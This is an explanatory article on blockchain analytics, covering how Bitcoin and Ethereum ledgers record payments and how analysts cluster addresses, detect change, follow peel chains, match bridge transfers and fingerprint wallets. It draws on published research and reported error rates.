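# Blockchain analytics and the record of tracing cryptocurrency to its owners

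## What does a blockchain record, and what does it leave out?

Blockchain analytics means reading the public records of cryptocurrencies to follow payments and work out who made them. A cryptocurrency is digital money run by a network of computers without a bank. Its blockchain is the ledger those computers share, which lists every payment since the currency began. Anyone can download the ledgers of Bitcoin and Ethereum, the two largest cryptocurrencies. The entries give addresses and amounts but no names, so police forces, tax authorities, banks and cryptocurrency businesses pay specialist companies to identify the owners where possible. The best known are Chainalysis, Elliptic and TRM Labs. Their work has contributed to seizures worth billions of dollars and to prosecutions for theft, money laundering and the sale of child abuse material.

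### Addresses, keys and the ledger

An address is a string of characters that can receive cryptocurrency. An ordinary address has a private key, a secret number that lets whoever has it spend the address's funds. According to *Ethereum accounts*, a page in Ethereum's documentation, wallet software picks a random number of 64 hexadecimal digits as the private key and calculates a public key from it. The software then puts the public key through a hash function (a formula that reduces any data to a short fingerprint) and keeps the last 20 bytes of the result as the address. The calculation can't be reversed, so a stranger who knows the address cannot work out the private key. Making an address and its key takes a fraction of a second and costs nothing. Nobody asks for a name, and one person can make thousands of addresses.

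The coins always stay on the ledger, and an owner holds only the key needed to spend them. Anyone else who gets the key, by theft or with a search warrant, can spend them too.

To pay somebody, the owner uses software that writes a transaction, a short message giving the source of the funds, the amount and the destination. The software signs the message with the private key and broadcasts it. The signature proves that a holder of the key approved the payment, without revealing the key. Other computers on the network check the transaction and pass it on. In Bitcoin, some members of the network, called miners, gather new transactions into blocks. *Using Blockchain Analysis From Investigation to Trial*, a guide for US federal prosecutors (Pelker, Brown and Tucker, 2021), gives an average of one block every ten minutes, with roughly 2,000 transactions in each. Every block contains a hash of the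 block before it, so changing an old payment would invalidate every later block.

The ledger has to be public for the system to work without a bank. A digital coin is only data, so its owner could try to spend it twice. A bank prevents this by checking its own books. In *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that first described the currency, the pseudonymous Nakamoto reasoned that without a bank, payees can rule out an earlier payment only if they know of all payments, so payers must announce every payment publicly. Nakamoto also calculated that an attacker with 10 percent of the network's computing power would have about a 0.09 percent chance of undoing a payment once five more blocks have followed it, which takes about 50 minutes. The chance keeps falling with each new block, so an investigator can return to a payment years later and find the entry unchanged.

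Nakamoto saw that a public ledger would reduce users' privacy and proposed a remedy. Banks protect their customers by keeping payments private, but Bitcoin would publish every payment without naming the people involved, much as a stock exchange publishes the time and size of each trade without the traders' names. Users were to create a new key pair for every transaction. Nakamoto conceded that a transaction drawing on several addresses would still reveal that they have the same owner, so identifying the owner of one address can link that person to many payments. Analysts later built on this weakness.

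### The same payment in Bitcoin and in Ethereum

Bitcoin's ledger records outputs, which are amounts that transactions have paid to addresses, rather than account balances. A wallet calculates a balance by adding up its unspent outputs. An output must be spent whole, so a payment uses up existing outputs and creates new ones, somewhat as a shopper hands over banknotes and gets change back.

Suppose Ana holds outputs of 0.6 and 0.5 bitcoin at two different addresses and owes a seller 0.8. Neither output is large enough, so her wallet uses both as inputs to one transaction, for a total of 1.1 bitcoin. The transaction creates an output of 0.8 at the seller's address and a second output, called the change, which returns 0.2999 to Ana at an address her wallet has just made. The remaining 0.0001 is the fee. The transaction has no separate entry for the fee, and the miner who adds the transaction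 to a block collects the difference between the inputs and the outputs.

| Part of the transaction | Address | Amount in bitcoin | Who is behind it (absent from the ledger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A1 | 0.6 | Ana |
| Input | A2 | 0.5 | Ana |
| Output | B1 | 0.8 | The seller |
| Output | A3 | 0.2999 | Ana, as change |
| Fee | None | 0.0001 | The miner |

An observer sees the four addresses, the amounts and the approximate time, can trace the 0.6 and the 0.5 back through every earlier transaction, and can see when somebody spends either of the new outputs. The record doesn't include Ana's name, the seller's name, what Ana bought, or the device and internet connection Ana used. It also doesn't mark A3 as change. The same record would result if Ana had paid 0.2999 and received 0.8 back, or if Ana owned all four addresses and had moved savings from one wallet to another. Analysts have to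 infer which of these happened.

Ethereum works more like a bank account. Each account has a running balance and a counter that numbers its outgoing transactions. If Ana's account holds 1.1 ether (Ethereum's currency) and pays out 0.8, the balance drops to 0.3 minus the fee. The payment creates no change and no new address, so an observer knows at once which amount was paid. Because the design doesn't encourage users to create fresh addresses, years of one person's activity may sit under a single address. But money from different sources merges in the balance, whereas Bitcoin would keep it in separate outputs.

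Ethereum also has contract accounts, which are controlled by program code instead of a private key. The code runs when a transaction calls it and can move funds according to its rules. Many currencies on Ethereum are contracts of this kind. Their code keeps a table of how many units each address owns, and a payment changes two entries in the table.

### Services between payer and payee

Much of the money on a blockchain passes through intermediaries, and several of them matter to anyone who wants to follow it.

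An exchange is a company that buys, sells and stores cryptocurrency for its customers. It usually holds the private keys itself and keeps many customers' coins together at its own addresses, so a transfer between two customers may appear only in the company's books. Many countries require exchanges to identify their users. Investigators most often look for a name in the resulting customer records, which include identity documents, bank details and login data.

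A stablecoin is a token that its issuer promises to keep at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. The largest are USDT, issued by Tether, and USDC, issued by Circle. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer.

A bridge moves value from one blockchain to another, usually by locking a token on the first and releasing or creating an equivalent on the second. The funds continue on a different ledger, so an investigator has to match the deposit with the payout. Some services swap tokens across blockchains without holding the user's keys. *A Survey of Transaction Tracing Techniques for Blockchain Systems* (2025) gives Synapse as an example and describes such services as spreading fast. US prosecutors use the term "chain hopping" for launderers' rapid switching between currencies to avoid being traced.

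A mixer pools many users' coins to hide which payment came from whom. A user sends in coins, and the service takes a fee and sends different coins to an unrelated address. Pelker and colleagues judged that this usually makes tracing "highly impractical". A CoinJoin has a similar effect without users handing their coins to a service. Several owners build one Bitcoin transaction together, and each signs only for their own inputs, which is possible because every input carries a separate signature. The transaction may look as if one person made it, although its inputs belong to different people.

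Monero and a few lesser-known currencies hide the parties and amounts in the ledger itself, so most of what follows does not apply to them.

### Tracing, clustering, attribution and control

News reports often say that investigators "traced" stolen cryptocurrency. The word may refer to any of four tasks, and success in one does not guarantee success in another.

Tracing, in the strict sense, means following funds from address to address, whether or not anyone knows the owners. Suppose the 0.8 bitcoin went to a thief who had copied Ana's two keys. Anyone can look up B1 on a blockchain explorer, a free website that displays the ledger, and watch where the money goes next. Pelker and colleagues compare this to following a transfer through bank records, and add that a warrant to seize stolen funds may need only a list of the transfers from the victim's address to where the money ended up.

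Tracing funds involves a choice once they have mixed. If an Ethereum account receives one stolen ether and one honest ether and then sends one ether on, the ledger does not show which of them left. Investigators need an accounting rule, such as "first in, first out" or a proportional split. *ABF-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents trace funds, sets the rule for each task in advance, along with the ledgers, the period, the direction of the search, the maximum number of hops and the points at which to stop. Every investigator therefore works from the same records, and a program can check the answers. The benchmark excludes naming real-world owners, and it also excludes speculative matches between deposits and withdrawals, which are often the only way to trace funds through a mixer.

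Clustering means grouping addresses that appear to have the same owner. *Tracing Your Account* (2026) describes the aim as finding the largest sets of addresses that one entity controls, and treats checking whether two particular accounts share an owner as a separate, narrower task. In the example, a correct cluster would contain A1, A2 and A3. The ledger has no field for ownership, so a cluster is always a judgement. An analyst can also have good reason to think that 5,000 addresses have the same owner without knowing who that owner is.

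Attribution links an address or cluster to a named person, organisation or service. The evidence comes from outside the blockchain. People post their addresses on forums and social media, undercover officers make purchases and note where the money goes, and exchanges answer subpoenas. Even a correct attribution may not give the investigator the name they want. If B1 belongs to an exchange, the attribution identifies the company but not the customer who made the deposit.

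Much cryptocurrency wealth has no public name attached. *Modern Portfolio Theory in the Crypto-Wilderness* (2026) compared the richest 0.1 percent of Ethereum accounts, sampled monthly, with a database of tags from the analytics provider Iknaio. On average, about 23 percent of the accounts had a tag, with monthly figures ranging from 11 to 35 percent. Many of those tags identified trading and lending programs, so the share that led to an identifiable person was smaller. These figures come from one database, and the larger commercial firms may well know more.

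Control is the power to move funds or to stop them from moving. Even investigators who have traced every transfer and identified the thief cannot move stolen bitcoin without the private key. They may find the key on a seized computer or a piece of paper, or the suspect may surrender it. If the coins have reached an exchange, the exchange holds the key and can act on a court order. The issuers of the stablecoins USDT and USDC can also block their tokens at any address. They don't need the key or the owner's name to do this, but the tokens must be traced and frozen before the holder swaps them for an asset that has no issuer.

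### The firms and their labels

A patient person could in principle do much of this work by hand, but large cases involve too many transactions, and free explorers generally don't offer clustering. A commercial market has developed to meet this need.

Elliptic began in London in 2013. Its clients are mainly banks and cryptocurrency businesses that want to avoid handling criminal money, though it also sells to government agencies. Michael Gronager, Jan Møller and Jonathan Levin founded Chainalysis in 2014, and it is now based in New York. It supplies law enforcement, government agencies and private companies in more than 70 countries, according to Fortune's short company profile, *Chainalysis*. Chainalysis (2026) advertises over 1,500 customers, with products for tax agencies, regulators, exchanges and national security services. The founders of TRM Labs, Esteban Castaño and Rahul Raina, moved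 to San Francisco in 2018 to start a company, and Fortune (2026) describes its software as familiar to law enforcement agencies. In October 2026 TRM Labs launched an AI investigation platform for government investigators, cyber threat analysts and compliance teams, which suggests that the business now extends well beyond tracing coins.

Customers pay analytics firms for software that graphs the flow of funds and, above all, for labels. A label is a name that a firm attaches to an address or cluster, such as the name of an exchange, a mixer or a darknet market. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) describes the business as selling attribution as a service and calls Chainalysis the market leader.

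The ledger is public, but the labels that attach names to addresses are private. Each firm builds its own collection and guards it as a trade asset, along with some of the methods behind it. Police and compliance officers also do much of their work inside the firms' systems. When an intruder using AI agents broke into Chainalysis in October 2026, the company told customers it had found no sign of access to their investigation graphs, notes or cases. The intruder did obtain names and email addresses of people who use the platform. Because the labels are secret, a defendant or an outside researcher can download every transaction that an analyst relied on but cannot check why the software put a particular name on an address.

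## How do analysts decide that many addresses have one owner?

Identifying the owner of one address links them only to payments through that address, so analysts use clustering to find the owner's other addresses. Academic researchers have published and tested the basic rules for clustering. According to *How to Peel a Million* (2022), by Kappos, Yousaf and colleagues, Chainalysis and similar companies use the best known of these rules, the multi-input heuristic, and others derived from it.

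### Addresses that spend together

The multi-input heuristic is the rule that all addresses spent together in one transaction have one owner. Each input needs a signature from its own private key, and usually one person or company holds all the keys. A program that applies the rule starts with each address in its own group, then reads through the ledger and merges the groups of any addresses that are inputs to the same transaction. It never splits a group, and the order in which it reads the transactions doesn't affect the result.

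Ana's payment to the seller is the first of three transactions in this example. She spends from A1 and A2, pays the seller at B1 and receives her change at A3. Somebody then pays Ana again at A2. In the second transaction, she spends that money together with the change at A3, and her new change goes to A4. In the third, the seller sends everything held at B1 and at a second address, B2, to an exchange.

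| Transaction | Input addresses | Groups afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | None | (A1) (A2) (A3) (A4) (B1) (B2) |
| 1. Ana pays the seller | A1, A2 | (A1, A2) (A3) (A4) (B1) (B2) |
| 2. Ana pays somebody else | A2, A3 | (A1, A2, A3) (A4) (B1) (B2) |
| 3. The seller pays an exchange | B1, B2 | (A1, A2, A3) (A4) (B1, B2) |
| 4. Ana and the seller take part in a CoinJoin | A1, B2 | (A1, A2, A3, B1, B2) (A4) |

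After three transactions the groups are correct but incomplete. Ana never spent from A1 and A3 together, but the program has joined them because she spent from each alongside A2. It has also shown that A3 received the change in the first transaction, which nobody could have known for certain at the time. A4 remains alone because Ana hasn't yet spent from it.

Ana has since received more money at A1, and the seller has received more at B2. They spend it together in the fourth transaction, a CoinJoin, so the program now treats them as a single owner. The merged group includes A2, A3 and B1, which took no part in the CoinJoin, and it will grow to include any address that either person later spends from together with an address in the group.

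Analysts therefore try to remove CoinJoins before they apply the rule. Schnoering, Bresson and Vazirgiannis (2026), in *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks*, tested clustering rules without that safeguard on 500 CoinJoins and found that the rules did not separate any pair of participants.

Shared public keys are stronger evidence that addresses have one owner. One public key can produce Bitcoin addresses in several formats, and *Quality over Quantity* (2026) describes a method, KeyLinker, that groups these addresses without false merges because their keys are identical. However, when Stütz, Stifter and colleagues added shared keys to the multi-input heuristic in *Reuse of Public Keys Across UTXO and Account-Based Cryptocurrencies* (2026), the number of clusters fell only slightly, from about 618.8 million to 616.8 million.

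Analysts can also link addresses using payments that never reach the blockchain. A user who has offered too low a fee may replace a waiting transaction with a new version. Both versions spend the same output, so the same keyholder must have signed them, and the discarded one may contain addresses that the final one lacks. For *Exploring Unconfirmed Transactions for Effective Bitcoin Address Clustering* (2023), Wang, Tong and colleagues recorded waiting transactions from five countries for eight months. Applying the multi-input heuristic to these as well cut the number of apparent owners by 2.3 percent, and new rules based on replacements and similar behaviour cut it by a further 9.8 percent. The network doesn't preserve discarded transactions, so this works only if somebody was recording them at the time.

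### Why the simple rule groups so much

The multi-input heuristic would find very little if people used a new address for every payment, as Nakamoto advised, and avoided combining money from different addresses. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering*, Harrigan and Fretter (2016) examined Bitcoin's first seven years and found that people reused addresses heavily and often combined funds when they could have kept them apart. Each reused address can connect several transactions, as A2 does in the example.

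Activity was also concentrated in relatively few clusters. Leaving aside one enormous cluster, Harrigan and Fretter counted 1,955 clusters with at least 1,000 addresses each. Together these held 16 percent of all addresses and accounted for 23 percent of the outputs ever created and 18 percent of those spent. Many belonged to large services such as exchanges, gambling sites and darknet markets. An analyst who identified the owners of these clusters would therefore know one party to a considerable share of all payments. Coinbase was an exception because it managed its addresses in a way that prevented the rule from grouping its customers' deposits and withdrawals into one cluster.

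Clusters mostly grew by absorbing single addresses, and two large ones rarely merged. Earlier findings therefore stayed stable, and analysts could treat a merger of two large clusters as a warning that the rule may well have made a mistake. The enormous cluster, with more than 10 million addresses, belonged to the exchange Mt. Gox, which for a time let customers import private keys from their own wallets. Once Mt. Gox spent from an imported address alongside others, the rule added the customer's earlier addresses to the exchange's cluster. Harrigan and Fretter examined the 0.01 percent of transactions that caused the largest jumps in cluster size while Mt. Gox was operating, and found that most spent from the Mt. Gox cluster.

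These findings explain why the rule groups so many addresses, but they don't show how often it is right. Harrigan and Fretter could cite only an earlier test of its accuracy, on exposed wallets, in which the rule linked more than 69 percent of the addresses.

### Finding the change

The multi-input heuristic misses addresses like A4. To add such an address to Ana's cluster before she spends from it, an analyst has to recognise it as change.

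Many wallets create a new address for change, while a payee may well give out an old one. If only one of a transaction's outputs goes to an address that has never appeared before, that output is probably the change. This clue fails in Ana's first payment if the seller's address was new too. The amounts are more helpful. People often pay round sums, and 0.8 is rounder than 0.2999. The two inputs were 0.6 and 0.5, and either would have covered a payment of 0.2999, so a wallet would have had no reason to use both unless the payment was 0.8. The change address may also have the same format as the input addresses, and the transaction that later spends the change tends to share technical traits with the one that created it.

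Möser and Narayanan (2021), in *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin*, measured how well such clues work. They needed transactions whose change was already known. As with A3, a later transaction can reveal the change in an earlier one, so they took transactions with two outputs, about three quarters of the total, and kept those in which one output had ended up in the same multi-input cluster as the inputs. This gave 53.41 million candidates.

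They then removed the doubtful cases, including transactions with both outputs in the payer's cluster, transactions from the Mt. Gox cluster, and transactions with unspent outputs. The largest group they removed, 15.17 million transactions, had change addresses that anyone could have recognised when the payment was made. The gambling site SatoshiDice, for instance, had used 50 change addresses for 5.77 million transactions. The final set contained 35.26 million transactions from 3.6 million clusters.

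Möser and Narayanan tested 26 heuristics on this set. Nine used the amounts or address types, and 17 compared the technical traits of successive transactions. Most found between 10 and 30 percent of the change outputs and made few mistakes. The table shows four of the heuristics.

| Clue | Change outputs found | Payments mistaken for change |
|---|---|---|
| Round payment amount (loosest version) | 46.7% | 1.2% |
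| Output smaller than every input | 30.6% | 2.6% |
| Same address type as the inputs | 23.7% | 3.1% |
| Same use of a time lock when spent | 30.7% | 0.3% |

The usefulness of the clues also changed over the years, as round amounts became less common and new Bitcoin features gave wallets more ways to differ. Möser and Narayanan therefore trained a random forest, a model that combines the results of many decision trees, to weigh all the clues together with details such as the amount, fee and date. They trained it on 80 percent of the data and tested it on the rest, keeping all transactions from any one cluster in the same set. At a setting where it mistook 0.06 percent of payments for change, the model found 82 percent of the change outputs. A simple vote among the clues found 39 percent at the same error rate.

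The test set is biased in a way that matters for criminal cases, because it contains only people who later combined their change with an address already linked to them. Someone who takes care to avoid this is less likely to appear in it. The known answers also come from the multi-input heuristic, so they include any errors it made. As a partial check, Möser and Narayanan tried the model on 268,774 payments between services labelled in a public database. The model would rank a randomly chosen change output above a randomly chosen payment about 98 percent of the time.

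### How one wrong guess spreads

A wrong guess about change can misplace far more than one address. If an analyst mistakes a payment from one exchange to another for change, the program merges the two companies' clusters of addresses. Further mistakes add more clusters, and researchers call this cluster collapse.

Möser and Narayanan's own model, though accurate, produced a severe case of wrongly merged addresses. They applied it to 310 million transactions and accepted a change output only when the model put the probability at 99 percent or more. In tests, that cut-off had produced an error rate of 0.044 percent, which would still mean more than 130,000 wrong links if it held across the blockchain. The accepted links formed a single cluster of 223.9 million addresses. Of 273 clusters with known labels, mostly exchanges, gambling sites and other services, 113 were merged into it.

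To prevent this, they also used the model's confident predictions about payments. If the model is almost sure that one cluster has paid another, the two should have different owners, so the program does not merge them. Two exchanges whose customers trade with each other every day will have many correctly recognised payments between them, which can outweigh one misread transaction. The restriction blocked 413,608 merges, some of which were probably valid. Seven pairs of labelled services still merged, compared with the 113 services lost before. A looser cut-off, which allowed an error rate of 1 percent, raised the number of collapses to 60.

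The older fresh-address rule did much worse when Möser and Narayanan applied it automatically, merging 177 of the 273 labelled clusters. Meiklejohn and colleagues had published the rule in 2013 with a warning that it needed manual checks.

Better clustering can also change an investigation's findings. With the restricted method, Möser and Narayanan could follow 937,330 bitcoin from 15 darknet markets to exchanges, up 13.8 percent from 823,839.

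The improvement did not carry over to a later test. Schnoering and colleagues used 500 transactions involving labelled services to check whether pairs of addresses were clustered correctly. Ordinary rules wrongly joined 22.7 percent of the pairs, and a re-implementation of Möser and Narayanan's method wrongly joined 22.4 percent. A neural network that compared each address's surroundings in the transaction graph reduced this to 8.8 percent, but it wrongly separated 25.5 percent of pairs, up from 15.8 percent. Mistakes are especially likely between services that have dealt with each other, as those in the sample had. The error rate for the whole blockchain may therefore be much lower, though investigators often need to separate such parties.

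### Following a peel chain

Recognising change also lets an analyst follow money through a peel chain, a series of payments that each take a small amount from a large sum and pass on the rest as change. Someone with 100 bitcoin might pay 2 to an exchange and keep 98 as change, then pay 3 and keep 95, and continue for hundreds of steps. If the analyst correctly picks the change output each time, they can link all of those transactions to one owner and see where the small payments went.

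Kappos and colleagues' method relies on owners behaving consistently. Large services create transactions with automated scripts, so their transaction patterns rarely vary. The program starts from a multi-input cluster and records where its transactions usually place the change (first or last in the list of outputs), which address types it uses and a few software settings. For each transaction in the chain, it checks whether an output is in the expected position, has an address type the cluster uses and was later spent in a transaction with matching settings. If exactly one output passes, the program follows it; otherwise, it stops.

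To test this, Kappos and colleagues needed clusters whose true ownership was known, and Chainalysis supplied the data. The company had verified one set of clusters by hand, typically by asking the services concerned. The other set came from CoinJoins, so each cluster was certain to include addresses from more than one owner. Kappos and colleagues narrowed the two sets down to 60 genuine and 60 false clusters of similar size and age.

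They first tried to tell genuine clusters from false ones. A random forest trained on the clusters' behavior was right 89.2 percent of the time. BlockSci, an open-source analysis program with a CoinJoin detector, was right 87.5 percent of the time but accepted 12 of the 60 false clusters as genuine, while the random forest accepted 6. Accepting a false cluster is the more dangerous mistake in an investigation because it attributes one person's payments to somebody else.

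They then followed peel chains out of the 60 genuine clusters. On average, the method increased the number of transactions in a cluster by 124 percent, and 0.02 percent of the additions were known to be wrong. Four older change rules had error rates between 12.7 and 64.19 percent in the same test.

The 0.02 percent figure is probably too low. Kappos and colleagues counted an addition as wrong only if Chainalysis had already tagged the transaction as belonging to an entity, so every untagged transaction counted as correct. Their first version had an error rate of 0.62 percent, which they lowered by studying its mistakes, adding a condition and running it again on the same clusters. All 60 clusters belonged to services, so the test provides little evidence about private individuals. Even so, these weaknesses can't easily account for the large gap between 0.62 percent and the older rules' error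 rates.

Kappos and colleagues also tried the method on real cases. They applied it to addresses that ransomware victims had posted on a help forum, and it linked two ransomware families, Dharma and Phobos. This fits an existing suspicion that the same people ran both. In the case against Roman Sterlingov over the mixer Bitcoin Fog, they looked for a path from an exchange withdrawal in 2011 to a deposit at the mixer. They tried following the money forwards but had to stop after one step, because two outputs looked alike. They then worked backwards from the deposit and reached the withdrawal in seven steps. But a backward search is less reliable, since any of the payers at each step may have been somebody else, and in 2011 all Bitcoin transactions had the same software settings.

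A technically skilled user could defeat the method at no cost by randomly varying those settings, so Kappos and colleagues warn investigators not to treat its output as definitive evidence.

### Clustering on Ethereum

None of these rules works directly on Ethereum or similar blockchains, where an ordinary transaction has only one sending account and produces no change. Analysts need different evidence to link one person's accounts on these blockchains.

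Exchanges provide the most useful evidence. An exchange usually gives each customer a personal deposit address and forwards the funds it receives there to a shared main wallet. If two accounts send funds to the same deposit address, they probably belong to the same customer. The exchange doesn't publish its deposit addresses, so analysts identify them by looking for this forwarding. For example, *Cryptocurrency Address Clustering and Labeling* (2020) describes a Binance customer who sent about 174.659 ether to an address, from which about 174.663 ether moved to the exchange's main wallet 111 blocks later.

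Wu, McTighe and colleagues (2022), in *Tutela*, turned this into a rule. Starting from a list of known exchange wallets, their program searches for addresses that forward nearly the same amount soon after receiving it. The two amounts may differ by at most 0.01 ether, and at most 3,200 blocks, then roughly half a day, may pass between the transfers. The program also gives each suspected deposit address a confidence score:

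confidence = 1 − ½ × (difference in amount ÷ 0.01) − ½ × (blocks elapsed ÷ 3,200)

The Binance transfer would score about 0.80. The program then links each account to the deposit addresses it has paid, and everything connected this way becomes one cluster. If a person sends funds from two accounts to the same deposit address at one exchange, and from one of those accounts to a deposit address at a second exchange, all of these addresses end up in the same cluster.

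The rule can wrongly group different people's addresses, because anyone can send money to a deposit address. An employer who pays wages straight into a worker's exchange account would end up in the worker's cluster, and so might the rest of the staff if they are paid from the same account. The rule also links no addresses for people who have never paid an exchange from two accounts. Wu and colleagues concede that most addresses remain unlinked to any other, and early users of their tool complained of this. They added a neural network that finds accounts with similar trading partners, but it always returns a fixed number of nearest matches, whether or not the owner has any other accounts.

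Bitcoin clusters can sometimes help show which Ethereum addresses have the same owner. The two currencies use the same kind of key, so one private key can control an address on each. Stütz and colleagues compared the public keys in six currencies and found about 1.6 million that appeared in more than one. If a Bitcoin cluster contains two such keys, the Ethereum addresses made from them should have the same owner too. This method grouped 497,289 Ethereum addresses into 62,681 clusters. That is a small share of the 226 million public keys they collected from Ethereum, and any mistake in the Bitcoin clustering carries over to the Ethereum clusters.

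### Matching transfers across bridges

Most bridges make it easy to match a deposit with its payout on the other blockchain. According to *Count of Monte Crypto* (2024), a bridge typically creates a unique number for the deposit and copies it into the payout. Zheng, Fu and colleagues reviewed the research on such matching in *SoK* (2026). In the largest study they found, researchers matched 99.8 percent of about 80 million transactions on 13 bridges, ten of which recorded an identifier.

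Without an identifier, analysts compare amounts and times. Suppose Ana sends 10,000 USDC into a bridge at two o'clock. An analyst who allows a fee of up to 3 percent and a delay of up to 30 minutes will look on the other blockchain for payouts of between 9,700 and 10,000 USDC by half past two. If the bridge recorded a destination address, the analyst can narrow the search further. If several payouts still fit, the matching program *ConneX* (2025) chooses the earliest, while some researchers accept a match only when there is a single candidate. Choosing the earliest finds more matches, but also more wrong ones when the bridge is busy.

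How well this matching works depends on what the bridge records and how long transfers take. Zheng and colleagues describe a study of transfers between Ethereum and Polygon, a related blockchain. Deposits usually completed quickly, so researchers got the best results by looking for matches within about 24 minutes, and they matched more than 93 percent. In the other direction, users could claim their money whenever they liked, which stretched the window to about 6.4 days. Timing was almost useless because so many transfers fell within that window, and the match rate for ordinary tokens dropped to 67.55 percent. These rates are the share of transfers for which researchers found a partner, and the studies differ in how they checked that the partner was the right one.

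Large language models have so far helped mainly with reading the records, since every bridge names its data fields differently. In *ConneX*, a model picks out the relevant fields and fixed rules do the pairing. Zheng and colleagues report that this method scored 0.97, where 1 means no missed or wrong pairs, compared with 0.71 when a language model chose the pairs itself.

Analysts can also use amounts and times to match deposits with payouts at an instant swap service, which normally pays out within minutes of each deposit. Services that split one deposit among several bridges are harder to trace, because most matching methods are designed for one payout per deposit. At an ordinary exchange, the public trail often ends at the deposit address. Matching usually fails there because the customer may trade a deposit, leave it for months or withdraw it in parts from the exchange's shared wallet.

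## What do spending habits and wallet software reveal?

The clustering rules depend on a direct link between addresses, such as a transaction that spends from both. Without one, analysts can compare the transactions themselves. Wallet programs build transactions in slightly different ways, and people tend to spend at certain hours, pay certain fees and return to the same services. A wallet fingerprint is a set of such traits that points to particular software or a particular user.

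### What wallet software writes into a Bitcoin payment

Ana chooses the payee and the amount, and her wallet program fills in the rest, including a version number. According to transactionfee.info's *Transaction Versions*, version 2 became available in July 2016 but remained rare until early 2017. Consentonchain's *Wallet Fingerprinting using nLocktime and nVersion* (2022) found that most of the open-source wallets it examined used version 2. A version 2 payment from late 2016 therefore stands out far more than one from today.

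A transaction's lock time sets the earliest block that may include it. Some wallets set it to zero, while others use a recent block number, which makes it less profitable for miners to redo recent blocks for the fees. consentonchain found that Bitcoin Core (the network's main software), Electrum and Sparrow used a recent block number. Wasabi, a wallet designed for privacy, combined a lock time of zero with transaction version 1, which made its users easier to spot. Someone who suspected two people of making a payment, and knew that only one of them used Wasabi, could check the payment's lock time and version for evidence of who made it.

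Each input also has a sequence number, which can signal that the sender may replace the waiting transaction with one that pays a higher fee. Wallets usually enter the highest possible number or one of the two just below it, and the lowest of the three signals that the transaction may be replaced. As transactionfee.info's *Transactions with unenforced locktimes* explains, a lock time has no effect unless at least one sequence number is below the maximum. Analysts can recognise a program that sets a lock time but leaves every sequence number at the maximum.

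Spark's *Bitcoin Wallet Fingerprinting*, a guide from a payments software company, covers several more traits:

- **Address type.** Most current wallets use a format called native SegWit by default. A payment from the newer Taproot format must come from software released after late 2021.
- **Order.** Electrum and Trezor Suite sort inputs by the transaction they came from and list the smaller output first. Bitcoin Core and Wasabi shuffle both.
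- **Fee.** Bitcoin Core estimates fees from past blocks, while Electrum can also look at the transactions now waiting. Their fees drift apart when demand changes quickly.
- **Signature length.** Bitcoin Core and Electrum repeat the signing step until they get a slightly shorter signature. A wallet that doesn't do this gets a short one about half the time.

Signature length is easy to misread. *How wallet fingerprints damage Payjoin privacy*, a developers' discussion from March 2026, concerns payments in which payer and payee both supply inputs to confuse analysts. In the opening analysis, one short and one long signature in the same payment counted as a strong sign of two wallets. Another participant pointed out that a single wallet could produce both by chance. A short signature is therefore weak evidence of which wallet made it, although a long one rules out Bitcoin Core and Electrum.

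### A worked example

Suppose an analyst has linked six payments to one extortionist and wants to know which of five wallets made them: Bitcoin Core, Electrum, Trezor Suite, Ledger Live or Wasabi. Each payment has one input and two outputs. The table uses Spark's description of these wallets.

| Trait found in all six payments | Wallets that fit | Chance that another wallet would match |
|---|---|---|
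| Native SegWit addresses | All five | Not applicable |
| Lock time at a recent block | Bitcoin Core, Electrum, possibly Trezor Suite | Wasabi: about 1 in 2,600 |
| Smaller output listed first | Electrum, Trezor Suite | Bitcoin Core or Wasabi: 1 in 64 |
| Short signature | Bitcoin Core, Electrum | A wallet that doesn't shorten signatures: 1 in 64 |

A program that shuffles two outputs puts the smaller one first half the time, so the chance of this happening six times in a row is 1 in 64. Wasabi now uses a recent block in 27 percent of its transactions, so the chance of six in a row doing so is 0.27 to the sixth power, or about 1 in 2,600.

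Electrum is the only wallet known to fit every row. Trezor Suite is harder to exclude because its makers haven't documented all of its behaviour. The comparison with Bitcoin Core depends entirely on the output order, which favours Electrum by 64 to 1. If Bitcoin Core made four times as many payments of this kind as Electrum, the odds would fall to 16 to 1. The extortionist may also have used a sixth program or set the fields by hand.

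The evidence would be much weaker with only one payment. Spark cites a study that covered eight wallets and identified the right program from a single transaction about half the time. David Corral Urbano, at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, raised accuracy from 18 to 45 percent across 14 wallets. Both studies found that traits were often better for ruling wallets out than for identifying the right one.

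Identifying a wallet program with certainty would still only name software that many other people use. Some developers deliberately keep their wallets' transactions alike for this reason. *Removal of BIP 125 RBF signalling in wallet transactions* (rkrux, 2026) proposed that Bitcoin Core's wallet stop signalling fee replacement, since the network now accepts replacements without it. Another developer replied that about 75 percent of transactions carried the signal, so wallets should settle on that value. An Electrum developer added that Electrum's developers had always tried to imitate Bitcoin Core's fingerprint and would prefer no change. rkrux then withdrew the code. At a 75 percent share, finding the signal in a payment rules out only about a quarter of all transactions.

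Fingerprints are more useful when the wallet software is unusual or when an analyst already has a short list, as when picking the change from two outputs. *Tumbling Down the Stairs* (2025) measured the habits of a mixing service called Anonymixer and used its wallet fingerprint to separate the mixer's internal addresses from those of its customers. But anyone can copy another wallet's traits, and a participant in the Payjoin discussion built a tool for this in 2023.

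### Hours, fees and favourite counterparties

An Ethereum address may hold years of activity, which analysts can use to build a profile of its owner's behaviour. Payment times suggest the owner's waking hours and time zone. Fees show whether the owner usually pays extra for faster processing, and counterparties show which services the owner uses. Two addresses with similar profiles may have the same owner.

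In *Blockchain is Watching You*, Béres, Seres and colleagues (2020) measured how much these habits reveal. To find pairs of addresses with a known common owner, they used the Ethereum Name Service, which lets people use a readable name in place of an address. Many users had put such names in their Twitter profiles. The researchers selected 129 names with exactly two addresses each and placed these pairs among 3,321 addresses that had sent at least five transactions.

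They described each address by the hours of its transactions, its fees relative to the network's average that day, and its position in the graph of who had paid whom. For the graph, they tried 12 algorithms that turn an address's surroundings into a list of numbers, so that addresses with similar trading partners get similar lists. A program then took one address from a known pair and ranked all the others by similarity to it.

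Counterparties were the best clue. The two strongest graph algorithms placed the true match among the 100 closest candidates almost 20 percent more often than hours or fees did. Combined, they provided 1.6 bits of information about the owner. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so 1.6 bits reduce it from 3,321 to roughly 1,100. Identifying one address would take 11.7 bits.

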